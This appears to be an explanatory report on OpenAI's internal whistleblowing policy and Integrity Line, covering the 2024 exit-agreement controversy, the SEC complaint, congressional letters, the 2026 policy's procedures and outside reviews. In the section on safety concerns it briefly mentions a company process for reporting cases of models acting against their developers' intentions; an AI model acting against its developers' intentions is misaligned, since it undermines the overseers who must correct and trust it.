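# OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy and Integrity Line

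## Why did OpenAI open a hotline and publish its policy?

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy sets out how staff can report misconduct or danger inside the company. One of the reporting channels is the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports at any hour. OpenAI opened the line in the spring of 2024, published a three-page policy that October, and replaced it with a thirteen-page version in January 2026. Between the line's opening and the policy's publication, a public dispute broke out over contracts that OpenAI had used to keep departing employees quiet. The dispute led to a complaint to a federal regulator and to letters from eight members of Congress.

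### What an internal channel is for

Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger from inside an organisation, either internally or to an outsider such as a regulator or journalist. An internal whistleblowing policy sets out whom staff can report to within the company, who will investigate, and what forms of retaliation the company promises not to use, such as dismissal, demotion, or less visible treatment like isolation. A hotline is for people who don't trust the ordinary route. For example, an engineer who thinks her manager is rushing a launch can't reasonably be expected to raise it with that manager first, and she risks less if she can report anonymously.

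Companies have their own reasons to want a channel for raising concerns. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes it as a pressure valve that lets management hear of problems early and makes staff less likely to take their fears and documents elsewhere. In the experience of the journalist who wrote it, people go to the press last, usually after raising the matter informally more than once and then trying the official channel. Executives, however, worry that an employee will give away trade secrets and call it whistleblowing.

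Whistleblower law mostly protects people who report that somebody broke the law, but much of what worries AI staff is legal. Citing press reports, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (2024) write that in 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4, then an unreleased OpenAI model, in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. An employee who objected would have been reporting a breach of the company's own procedure, and it is doubtful that any statute would have covered the report. At a company without such a procedure, the employee would have had no breach to report. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst, told Transformer that a law protecting reports of illegal conduct may do little for someone warning of a catastrophe that no law yet addresses. California adopted the first state-level protections for AI whistleblowers only in 2025, so in 2024 an employee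 with this kind of worry depended heavily on whatever the company itself had promised.

### The line, the exit agreements and the open letter

OpenAI (2026) says the Integrity Line began in April 2024 and describes it as an option for employees who would rather not go to their manager, HR, Compliance or Legal. In a July 2024 letter to senators, quoted by Warren and Trahan, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon gave the date as March 2024. Perhaps one date marks the announcement and the other the opening. Either way, OpenAI set up the line before the events that made its treatment of staff a public issue.

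OpenAI doesn't explain in its own account why it opened the hotline when it did. The most likely explanation is that the hotline was part of the governance changes OpenAI made after November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days. Warren and Trahan note reports that the company then set up an audit committee and a new conflicts-of-interest policy. An anonymous hotline fits with these changes, but the link is inferred from the timing.

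The exit agreements became public on May 17, 2024. Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, had seen the document that OpenAI gave to departing employees. She wrote that it forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the agreement existed would violate it (quoted in Willison, 2024). A contract like this is called a non-disparagement agreement, and it rules out even true criticism. OpenAI's version was unusual because anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many, that was probably worth millions of dollars.

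Piper's second story, excerpted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, showed how OpenAI pressured former employees to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the offer expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. After one former employee declined to sign and sought legal advice, OpenAI stopped saying that it could cancel his equity and said instead that it could prevent him from selling it. That threat was nearly as strong, because OpenAI is a private company and its staff can't sell their shares on an exchange. They depend on sales that the company arranges, known as tender offers.

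Altman apologised on X the day after the first story. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and said of the provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." He, Kwon and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, took questions from staff at a meeting on May 22, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel vested equity. It also released them from their non-disparagement terms "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported. People whose contracts also barred OpenAI from criticising them remained bound.

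The Integrity Line was open throughout this period, but it only gave staff a way to speak to the company. It did not affect the exit agreements, which restricted what they could say to anyone else.

Former employees made that argument on June 4, when thirteen people published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI, and two at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Seven gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The other six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

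The signatories reasoned that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to tell governments about them, and none to tell the public. They argued that until governments oversee the companies effectively, staff are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements stopped staff from raising concerns with anyone except the companies "that may be failing to address these issues". The signatories considered ordinary whistleblower protections insufficient because these "focus on illegal activity". They asked AI companies for four commitments, which together meant letting staff criticise freely on matters of risk, giving them an anonymous way to raise concerns beyond management, and not punishing those who go public once other routes have failed.

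OpenAI replied to the letter by agreeing that "rigorous debate is crucial" and saying it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reported, along with a safety committee led by board members and company safety leaders. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* says the company "also created" a hotline straight after giving its response to the letter, so a reader could easily mistake the hotline for a concession, although it was at least a month old by then.

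Platformer was also sceptical of the letter, which it found short on specifics. The one concrete allegation Kokotajlo had made to the *New York Times* was about the Bing test, and Microsoft denied it. Microsoft later reversed its denial, which weakens Platformer's objection. People who believe their contracts forbid them to disclose details also tend to leave them out of letters.

### The complaint and the questions from Congress

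The May reports were mostly about limits on criticising OpenAI in public. In July, a new allegation emerged that the company's contracts also discouraged staff from talking to the government. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a Washington law firm, had filed a complaint for one or more anonymous whistleblowers with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. The firm followed it with a letter to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, on July 1, according to *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*. The *Washington Post* first reported the story on July 13. The SEC enforces rules against contracts that deter people from reporting to it, and those rules also cover privately held companies, as Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) explains.

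Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists what the firm considered unlawful in the agreements:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for telling the SEC about violations of securities law.
- Staff needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements confidential, although the agreements themselves contained violations.
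- Staff had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward and support whistleblowers.

The lawyers wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure clause, make the company tell past and present employees their rights, and fine it for each improper agreement. They knew OpenAI was already changing its paperwork. In the letter to Gensler, which Daily Sabah (2024) quotes from a Reuters report, they referred to "prior NDAs" and to the company's current efforts to comply. They argued that the SEC should still act, to send a message to the rest of the industry.

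OpenAI denied the substance of the complaint. It said its policies protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures, according to an Associated Press story in Business Standard, and repeated that it had removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. This doesn't fully answer the complaint, which was about contracts. A company's contracts can restrict disclosures even when its handbook allows them.

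It is unclear whether the SEC ever opened an investigation into the agreements. The agency did not immediately comment when the Associated Press asked about the complaint that July, according to the AP report *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, carried by ABC News.

Within days, on July 22, Senators Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King (2024) sent Altman twelve questions on safety and employment. They asked him to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and to remove any other term that could penalise critics, such as exclusion from tender offers. They also asked what procedures staff had for raising safety concerns. They noted that OpenAI's supplier code of conduct requires suppliers to have whistleblower channels and strict rules against retaliation, and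 asked whether OpenAI followed these practices itself and to whom its own channels reported.

Kwon wrote back on July 31 that employees had ways to raise concerns and that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements except mutual ones, according to a syndicated report on NDTV. He cited the Integrity Line and said that the employee handbook banned retaliation and allowed reports to any government agency.

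Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican, wrote the next day with narrower questions. Grassley (2024) asked for copies of the revised agreements and for the number and outcomes of SEC investigations of OpenAI since 2023. He also asked how many times employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had allowed it. This last question concerned the alleged consent requirement, since any record of such requests would show that at least some employees had understood their contracts that way. In a *Washington Post* story that the Press Herald carried, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that "OpenAI's whistleblower policy" protected the right to report to government at any level. Grassley's office said that the company had not yet handed over the records his staff had been requesting since July 19.

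Warren and Trahan had read Kwon's answer when they wrote on August 8, and they asked for information it had left out. They wanted to know how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, what had come of them, and whether OpenAI had formally or informally penalised anyone who made one. They also requested every version of the employee handbook since January 2022 and asked which document would prevail if the handbook and an employment agreement conflicted, which OpenAI's denial had not settled. They set a deadline of August 22, a week after Grassley's. It is unclear whether OpenAI gave any of the three a full written answer.

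### Publication in October 2024

OpenAI put the three-page policy on its website in October 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). It was the first frontier AI company (a developer of the most advanced models) to publish its internal whistleblowing policy, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (AIWI, 2026). AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a nonprofit that supports people inside such companies.

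OpenAI probably published its policy mostly because of outside pressure. The Right to Warn letter was addressed to the whole industry, and two of its signatories came from Google DeepMind, yet Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published their policies in January 2026. OpenAI's exit agreements, and the complaint and congressional letters that followed, set it apart from those companies in 2024. OpenAI's wording also suggests that it was responding to pressure. On its web page about the policy, OpenAI justifies the policy by the need for "rigorous debate", a phrase from its reply to the open letter in June. It also states that the policy "expressly prohibits harassment and retaliation", the exact words Kwon had used to describe the handbook to the senators.

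Pressure may explain why OpenAI published its policy, but some version was already in force, since the company's spokesperson cited it on August 1. Each page of the published text is marked "v.10.2024", and without the earlier handbook an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI improved the wording before publishing it. Companies can also publish their policies without a scandal. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, became the second company to publish its policy about a year later, and AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that he welcomed its doing so without a scandal.

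Publishing the policy also required OpenAI to disclose less than a full answer to Congress would have. Warren and Trahan had asked for the rules and for a record of how the Integrity Line worked in practice, but OpenAI published only the rules. More than a year later, when Transformer looked at the policy, OpenAI had still not committed to publishing figures on how staff used its channels or what came of their reports.

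## What does the policy promise, and what happens to a report?

The current Raising Concerns Policy is dated January 12, 2026. OpenAI still presented it as the latest text on its web page in July 2026 and does not appear to have issued another since. Nine of the thirteen pages apply to everyone, and the other four are an appendix of rules for particular countries.

The policy has two procedures. One is for Misconduct, which mostly means breaking a law or a company rule. OpenAI investigates these reports and commits to some deadlines. The other is for AI Safety Concerns, which are worries that OpenAI's technology could cause harm, whether or not anyone broke a rule. OpenAI reviews these reports but doesn't commit to any deadlines.

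### Who can report, and to whom

The policy covers employees, interns, agents, contract workers and anyone else who provides services to OpenAI. The definition does not include former employees, although the 2024 dispute began with them. In a footnote, OpenAI asks contract workers to raise concerns with their own employer first, unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency.

Someone can report Misconduct to a manager, HR, Legal, the security investigators, Compliance (the team that oversees the reporting system) or the Integrity Line. Some countries also have a grievance committee. The 2024 list included only managers, HR, Legal and the Integrity Line.

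OpenAI prefers that staff first raise AI Safety Concerns in ordinary discussions, such as research or launch meetings, because judging them can be "a high context endeavor". Staff can still go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. OpenAI also asks people who dislike a decision to consider whether their colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and real debate. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is sensible advice in a company where people argue about risk every week, but a junior researcher may not know how the debate went.

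The Integrity Line accepts spoken and written reports. Compliance runs it and can use it to ask an anonymous reporter questions or request a meeting, which the reporter can refuse. OpenAI states that it has "no way to access the metadata to determine your identity". The line's web address is outside OpenAI's domain, which suggests that an outside vendor hosts it and makes the statement more believable. But a report's contents can also help identify the reporter. If only four people knew about a problem, the reporter must be one of them or someone they told.

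The 2024 policy prohibited OpenAI personnel from "seeking out the identity" of anyone who reported anonymously through the line. The 2026 policy omits that ban. It instead has the statement about metadata, a promise to share names only with people who need to know them, and, for AI Safety Concerns, a promise to respect a request for anonymity. None of these prohibits a manager from trying to work out who wrote a report. The ban may remain in an internal handbook, and a manager who punished the suspected author would still be breaking the rule against retaliation.

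### Good faith and retaliation

OpenAI promises to protect people who report in good faith. The 2024 policy did not define that term, but OpenAI now defines it as a reasonable belief that Misconduct may have occurred or that an AI Safety Concern needs more attention. Bad faith means reporting something one knows to be false or misleading. An employee who turns out to be wrong is therefore still protected if the belief was reasonable. A report based on a sincere but unreasonable belief meets neither the definition of good faith nor that of bad faith.

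The policy now also defines retaliation as any adverse action that someone takes because a person used their rights under the policy, or that is meant to discourage people from raising concerns. Examples include dismissal, demotion, isolation, reduced responsibilities and harassment. OpenAI had earlier seen less need to spell this out. In its survey answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), part of that nonprofit's grading of AI companies, OpenAI argued that the law already counts dismissal, demotion and pay cuts as retaliation.

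The definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Some such exception is necessary, because otherwise a weak employee could block a bad review by filing a report first. But a manager can also easily use a bad review to punish someone. Suppose an engineer with years of good ratings raises a concern in March and gets a poor rating in June. Whether the rating is retaliation or performance management depends on whether her manager was reacting to the concern or to her work, and the written record looks the same either way. OpenAI doesn't say who has to prove the motive, or whether suspicious timing counts as evidence.

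The 2026 revision also extends protection to people who help a colleague raise a concern and people who refuse to take part in misconduct. But it softens the warning against retaliation. Under the 2024 text, those who retaliate "will be subject to discipline", while under the 2026 text, retaliation "may result in discipline".

### Reporting to an outside authority

Staff can report to government authorities without telling OpenAI first, and the ban on retaliation covers them if they do so in good faith. The 2024 policy listed three federal agencies, including the SEC, and any other agency that enforces laws. OpenAI has since added Congress and the California Attorney General's hotline, which OpenAI says is for reporting potentially catastrophic safety issues or breaches of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53).

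In 2024 OpenAI said explicitly that staff could "provide documents or other information" to the agencies. The main text of the 2026 policy omits this useful phrase and refers only to reporting concerns. It also classes "taking OpenAI's documents outside of our IT system, unless protected by law" as theft. An employee who wants to bring evidence to a regulator therefore has to work out what the law protects, preferably before copying anything.

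Journalists and campaign groups do not count as outside authorities. The policy lists media leaks as a type of Misconduct, so staff are supposed to report colleagues who talk to the press without permission. On its web page, OpenAI says confidentiality agreements still bar current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, and gives US national security as a reason.

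This is hard to reconcile with another of the company's survey answers. The Future of Life Institute asked whether the policy explicitly protected disclosures to external parties, such as regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups, when internal channels fail. OpenAI chose "Full", the broadest option, but its note on the answer cited only the clause on government agencies. The policy supports that narrower claim better than it supports an answer of "Full".

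### What happens to a Misconduct report

OpenAI describes seven steps:

1. Acknowledge: the company aims to confirm receipt within two business days.
2. Assign: after checking for conflicts of interest, it sends the report to a team. If there is a credible allegation that someone broke a law or policy, investigators take over, usually from Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or Security Legal. A report that is too vague may go no further. The company may notify the board's Audit Committee of serious allegations.
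3. Fact-finding: the investigator collects documents and interviews the people involved.
4. Analyse: the investigator or the relevant team tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy.
5. Align: the investigator discusses the findings with HR and others who need to know, then takes them to "the appropriate manager" to settle the outcome and any discipline.
6. Close: the company tells the person who reported that the matter is resolved, and shares what it can about the outcome. Absent extenuating circumstances, it gives an update within 30 days of the initial report.
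7. Check: for some types of concern, including retaliation, discrimination and harassment, the company may get in touch 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes, to ask whether the person needs support or has suffered retaliation.

If an employee reports harassment on Monday, March 2, she should have an acknowledgement by Wednesday, March 4, and an update by April 1. The update can be that the investigator is still working, because the investigation has no deadline. If the case closes on April 20, the check would come between May 20 and June 4.

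The 2024 policy included none of these dates. People who gave their names might get feedback "as appropriate and on a case-by-case basis", but the policy did not promise any to anonymous reporters.

The fifth step, in which the investigator takes the findings to a manager, looks like the weakest. OpenAI promises to check for conflicts of interest when it assigns a case, but makes no similar promise about this manager, who may have hired the accused or depend on them to meet a deadline. AIWI also noted that the policy has no separate procedure for accusations against senior leaders and no way to appeal.

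### What happens to an AI Safety Concern

Here, OpenAI says Compliance's goal is to determine whether "the right decision makers" are deciding, or have decided, based on sufficient information. Compliance does not set out to establish whether a model is safe or whether somebody did wrong.

Compliance takes the concern to people with relevant expertise. If together they conclude that it is about a business or policy decision that the appropriate people have made or are making, the review can end there. Otherwise, they may escalate it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Compliance tells the person who raised the concern when the review is over. The policy sets no deadline for a first reply, an update or the end of the review. OpenAI states that the process "is not considered a formal investigation in nature".

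Where the concern ends up matters because these bodies have very different powers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for testing and handling severe risks from its models, describes them. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence before a launch and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints its members for one-year terms, makes the final decision and can decide without the group. The Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require information from management, and the board can reverse them. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) added that the committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. The power to overrule management therefore lies with the board and its committee, but the policy gives the employee no direct route to either, and Compliance and the experts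 choose where the concern goes.

A separate process for safety concerns is still an improvement on 2024, when an AI safety concern was reportable only if someone had broken a law, a regulation or a company policy. OpenAI referred other objections, such as a belief that a launch was too risky, to the teams responsible for the subject, which could easily be the team behind the launch. Now someone outside that team looks at the objection and can escalate it. However, Compliance can still classify a concern as a business or policy decision and leave it with the people who made that decision.

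Employees may have other routes when a model has already done something dangerous. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which covers how the company meets its legal duties, describes an incident response plan that includes "employee escalation" as one way to detect a problem. Response teams then look for the root cause, which is closer to an investigation than anything the Raising Concerns Policy offers for an AI Safety Concern. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out a process, introduced in September 2026, for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases of models acting against their developers' intentions. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes it as a new way to report safety issues internally. These processes are mainly for things that models do, so a worry about a decision, such as launching too early,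 still belongs under the Raising Concerns Policy.

### An example: the skipped test

Suppose OpenAI's rules require a test of whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and two days before launch an engineer discovers that nobody has run the test.

If the person leading the launch knew about the requirement and dropped the test to save time, that would be an intentional breach of an AI policy, and so Misconduct. The engineer could expect an investigator, an acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days. If the launch lead honestly thought that results from an earlier model would do, the report would be an AI Safety Concern, because noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework is the first example on OpenAI's list of those concerns, with no condition about intent. Compliance would then check whether the right people had enough information, and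 the engineer would wait for however long that took.

She knows the test didn't happen, but she probably doesn't know why. Fact-finding could establish the reason, but OpenAI does it only for reports it has already treated as possible Misconduct.

The definitions don't settle the matter either. The definition of Misconduct starts with any conduct that violates OpenAI policy, which would include a careless breach, but later in the same sentence it lists "intentional violations of AI policies". The narrower reading, that a breach of an AI policy must be intentional, seems more likely, since the word "intentional" would otherwise have no effect, and it appears again in the list of examples. A breach of law or regulation, however, doesn't have to be intentional to count. OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework partly to comply with SB 53, and the framework commits the company to evaluating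 covered models before deployment. If skipping the test also broke the law, it would be Misconduct even if the launch lead didn't intend a violation.

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI directs employees who suspect a violation to the Raising Concerns Policy and promises to "track and appropriately investigate" any reported noncompliance. Yet the policy may send the same report into a process that is expressly not a formal investigation. OpenAI probably revised the policy without updating the framework, which dates from April 2025 and links to the 2024 version of the policy. Under that version, breaches of safety policy counted as misconduct whether they were careless or deliberate. The current policy, though longer, may therefore offer less to an employee who reports a careless breach.

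OpenAI may yet fix this. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI was still applying the framework on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

The wording of the engineer's report could matter. If she has reason to think somebody knowingly skipped the test, she should probably say so, because good faith requires only a reasonable belief that Misconduct may have occurred. OpenAI also invites reports from people who aren't sure whether what they saw qualifies.

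Neither procedure pauses the launch, and even the two-day acknowledgement could arrive on launch day. The Preparedness Framework has a fast track that lets the Safety Advisory Group handle a rapidly developing severe risk. The Raising Concerns Policy doesn't mention it, so the engineer would have to know about it or rely on Compliance to think of it.

### What the country appendix adds

The policy's largest additions are for the European Union, and they apply in member states where OpenAI has 50 or more employees. Where EU whistleblower law requires it, OpenAI extends the policy's protections to former employees, job applicants, suppliers, shareholders, volunteers and people who help someone report. The protections also cover reports about possible breaches of EU law, even when it is unclear how that law applies. People who report can ask for a meeting with Compliance, and OpenAI will not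 reveal their identity beyond authorised personnel without their explicit consent, unless the law requires disclosure. OpenAI promises staff elsewhere only that it will share their identity on a need-to-know basis.

The EU section is also the one place where the policy allows that going public might be protected. It gives three circumstances in which this may be so:

- The person reported internally or to a competent authority, and nobody took appropriate action within the legal time limit.
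- The person reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.
- The person reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation, or that someone might conceal or destroy evidence.

This is a cautious summary of EU law ("may be protected only in limited circumstances"), and OpenAI promises nothing beyond what the law provides. Still, an engineer in Dublin who tells a newspaper about an imminent danger may have protection that the policy doesn't offer a colleague in San Francisco who makes the same disclosure.

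The other country sections are shorter. The Irish section lists further authorities, such as the Protected Disclosures Commissioner, and the Indian section covers sexual harassment complaints, which go to a committee under Indian law. The sections for Korea and the United Arab Emirates give reporters less privacy. In Korea, OpenAI may need to confirm the identity of someone who reports workplace or sexual harassment, and in the United Arab Emirates it may have to disclose a reporter's identity to the government during an official investigation.

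## Does the policy meet the demands of former employees and outside reviewers?

OpenAI has not given former employees everything they asked for in 2024. It has mostly stopped using contracts to prevent criticism, and it runs an anonymous reporting channel. But reports go only to the company, and OpenAI offers no protection to staff outside the EU who go public. Two outside organisations have reviewed the policy. AIWI called it the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company has published, while the Future of Life Institute gave it 5.4 out of 10, slightly less than it gave Anthropic.

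### The four principles of the open letter

The signatories of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not use agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
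3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which they can also raise concerns with the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In return, the signatories accepted that staff should try an adequate anonymous process first, once one exists.

*My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* (Saunders, June 2024) gives examples of how a company might keep or break each principle. The examples are a useful standard for judging OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), although Saunders wrote them before OpenAI had published any version of the policy.

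The policy doesn't mention non-disparagement agreements, so the best evidence on the first principle is OpenAI's response to the company survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI said it has confidentiality clauses that could limit some public disclosures, but not disclosures inside the company or to regulators. It said it has no non-disparagement clauses, except where a current or former employee has entered into a mutual one. It had given the institute the same answer in the summer of 2025.

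The exception for mutual agreements still violates the principle as written, because the signatories objected to any agreement that prohibits criticism about risk. This exception is a much smaller problem than the exit agreements of 2024. Saunders also complained that OpenAI hadn't said whether it might bar critics from ever selling their shares. The policy doesn't address this, and in most countries it doesn't cover former employees, who have the most to lose from such a ban.

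OpenAI is further from meeting the demand for an anonymous process. In Saunders's example of a good channel, an anonymous report goes simultaneously to every board member, to a regulator if relevant, and to a technical expert at a government body with no regulatory power, so someone without a conflict of interest sees it whatever the company does. His example of a bad channel is a phone line to one board member, who can identify the caller and keep an embarrassing concern quiet.

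The Integrity Line is somewhere between the two. OpenAI says it can't identify anonymous reporters from metadata, which is better than the phone line, but outsiders have no way to verify this. Reports go to Compliance, which doesn't have to pass them to the board. An engineer could get closer to Saunders's model by also sending her report to the California Attorney General's hotline on the same day, but she would still have no direct route to the board. The policy also wouldn't clearly protect her if she went to an independent expert organisation, because it counts only government bodies as outside authorities.

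OpenAI told the Institute in a survey that whistleblowers can submit reports to a board member or board committee, and to an independent third party. The policy lists neither as a recipient, though by "third party" OpenAI may have meant the outside vendor that appears to host the Integrity Line. Former employees could probably use the line, since its web address is public. But when the Institute asked whom the policy protects from retaliation, OpenAI did not select former employees.

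OpenAI defends its position on open criticism by distinguishing between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets, a distinction the signatories had already accepted. The disagreement is about the other information that a company can call confidential. Saunders gives the example of a company whose staff openly say among themselves that it doesn't care whether its AI makes fair decisions. An employee who repeated this outside would reveal nothing about how the technology works, but at OpenAI it would probably still count as an unauthorised disclosure, which the policy treats as Misconduct. OpenAI promises to protect "robust and good faith internal discussion", but the signatories also wanted to be able to speak to the public.

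The last principle covers what happens when internal reporting fails. Saunders imagines a company that gives itself 30 days to respond to an anonymous report. The employee waits, hears nothing, and then talks to a reporter while revealing as little confidential information as possible. He thinks the company should not punish her. Outside the EU, an OpenAI employee gains no new right to speak publicly if OpenAI misses its 30-day deadline for an update.

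OpenAI has a reasonable worry about this demand, since an employee would decide alone that the process had failed, and nobody can take back a leaked document. But the signatories agreed to report internally first only if the process also took their concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts. OpenAI doesn't offer such a process, so by the signatories' reasoning, its staff remain free to go straight to the public.

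### What former employees have said since

Few former employees seem to have publicly assessed the policy or the Integrity Line. Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, told a Senate subcommittee that insiders need "a clear point of contact, and legal protections". He testified a month before OpenAI published its policy and did not assess the Integrity Line.

Daniel Ziegler, another signatory, responded in June 2024 to the statement in which OpenAI had cited its hotline, telling CNN that it was "really hard to tell from the outside" how seriously the company took its safety commitments, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. Kokotajlo has joined AIWI's campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, which suggests that he thinks publication is worthwhile but does not show what he thinks of OpenAI's text. Saunders and Ziegler now work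 at Anthropic, so any judgment they made of the current policy would be of a competitor's policy.

NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that three researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 say the company punished them for speaking out on safety or working with outside researchers, and that OpenAI denies this.

### AIWI's review

AIWI first examined the three-page policy of 2024. It compared the policy with the EU's whistleblowing directive, best-practice principles from Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, and what OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute. Outside experts contributed, including Wim Vandekerckhove, a business ethics professor who leads work on the international standard for whistleblowing systems, and Sonya Smallets, a San Francisco employment lawyer. Ashley Gjøvik, who faced retaliation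 at Apple after raising concerns internally, also took part.

They identified seven priority issues that they thought would deter well-informed insiders from reporting safety concerns internally:

- The legal team, whose job is to protect the company, had too much control over reports.
- There was no sign of independent governance or of board accountability for the system.
- OpenAI did not describe any monitoring of the system or publish results.
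- It made no commitment to keep reporters informed.
- It was unclear whether staff could enforce the promised protections.
- It was also unclear who should receive which concerns, and what would trigger an independent investigation.
- OpenAI did not explain who could learn a reporter's identity.

Transformer also criticised the legal team's role, in December 2025.

AIWI published its assessment in January 2026, after OpenAI released the new version of the policy. It found that OpenAI had significantly or partially addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. The three critical improvements were the central role for Compliance, the separate category for AI Safety Concerns, and the deadlines for replying to people who report concerns.

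The revision was less complete than these numbers suggest. AIWI called the first two improvements partial because it couldn't tell how independent Compliance is or whether the experts who review safety concerns come from outside the company. The third improvement covers only Misconduct reports.

AIWI also noted that OpenAI still lacks an appeal process and, outside the EU, a rule requiring consent to share a reporter's identity. It said OpenAI doesn't explain how it keeps Compliance separate from Legal, HR and executives, and doesn't mention any performance measures or regular reports on the system to the board, staff or public.

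OpenAI may do some of these things without writing them down, as AIWI acknowledged. But when employees decide whether to report, they have to go by what they can see. Some will stay silent because they don't know about a protection, and others will rely on one that doesn't exist.

It is hard to tell how much the review influenced the new policy. AIWI had sent its findings to OpenAI's leadership and discussed them with the company, which replied that it was already revising the policy. California had also passed SB 53 in September 2025, and the new policy refers to it, so the law probably accounts for some of the changes. AIWI promised a fuller evaluation against international standards and California law, but does not appear to have published one. Its latest assessment is therefore still preliminary and based on reading the document.

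### The AI Safety Index

For the Summer 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute scored each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items. It took most of the items from international standards and the EU directive and added some about AI. It sorted the items into five groups and averaged the group scores.

| Group | Items | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
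| Reporting channels, access and coverage | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Protection and measures against retaliation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Investigation | 5 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| System governance | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AI safety provisions | 4 | 6 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Overall | 29 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 4.7 |

OpenAI's 2024 policy had scored 4.8 in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). The later improvement came mainly from the investigation category, where OpenAI's score rose from 2 to 6 after it added deadlines.

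OpenAI's zero for system governance covers five areas: measuring how well the system works, rules on keeping and deleting data, secure record-keeping, staff training, and independent certification. The Institute gives 0 when it has no information, and none of its 16 survey questions on whistleblowing covered these areas, so a company could score only if it had published or volunteered the details. Anthropic and Google also got 0, and Meta got 2 only because it received full marks for training. OpenAI's zero therefore means the Institute found no evidence, and the company may well train its staff or keep secure records.

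Still, OpenAI could easily disclose more. The Institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as examples of transparency about internal whistleblowing, which can include publishing annual statistics. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that training matters too, because many of the current and former insiders AIWI interviewed at frontier AI companies did not know about or understand their employer's system.

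### Scores that don't fit the text

Some of the Institute's individual scores are hard to reconcile with the policy. The Institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, although OpenAI says it can communicate with anonymous reporters through the Integrity Line. That score is almost certainly a mistake, since the Institute gave 10 to the earlier *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), which offered anonymous reporting without describing any two-way contact.

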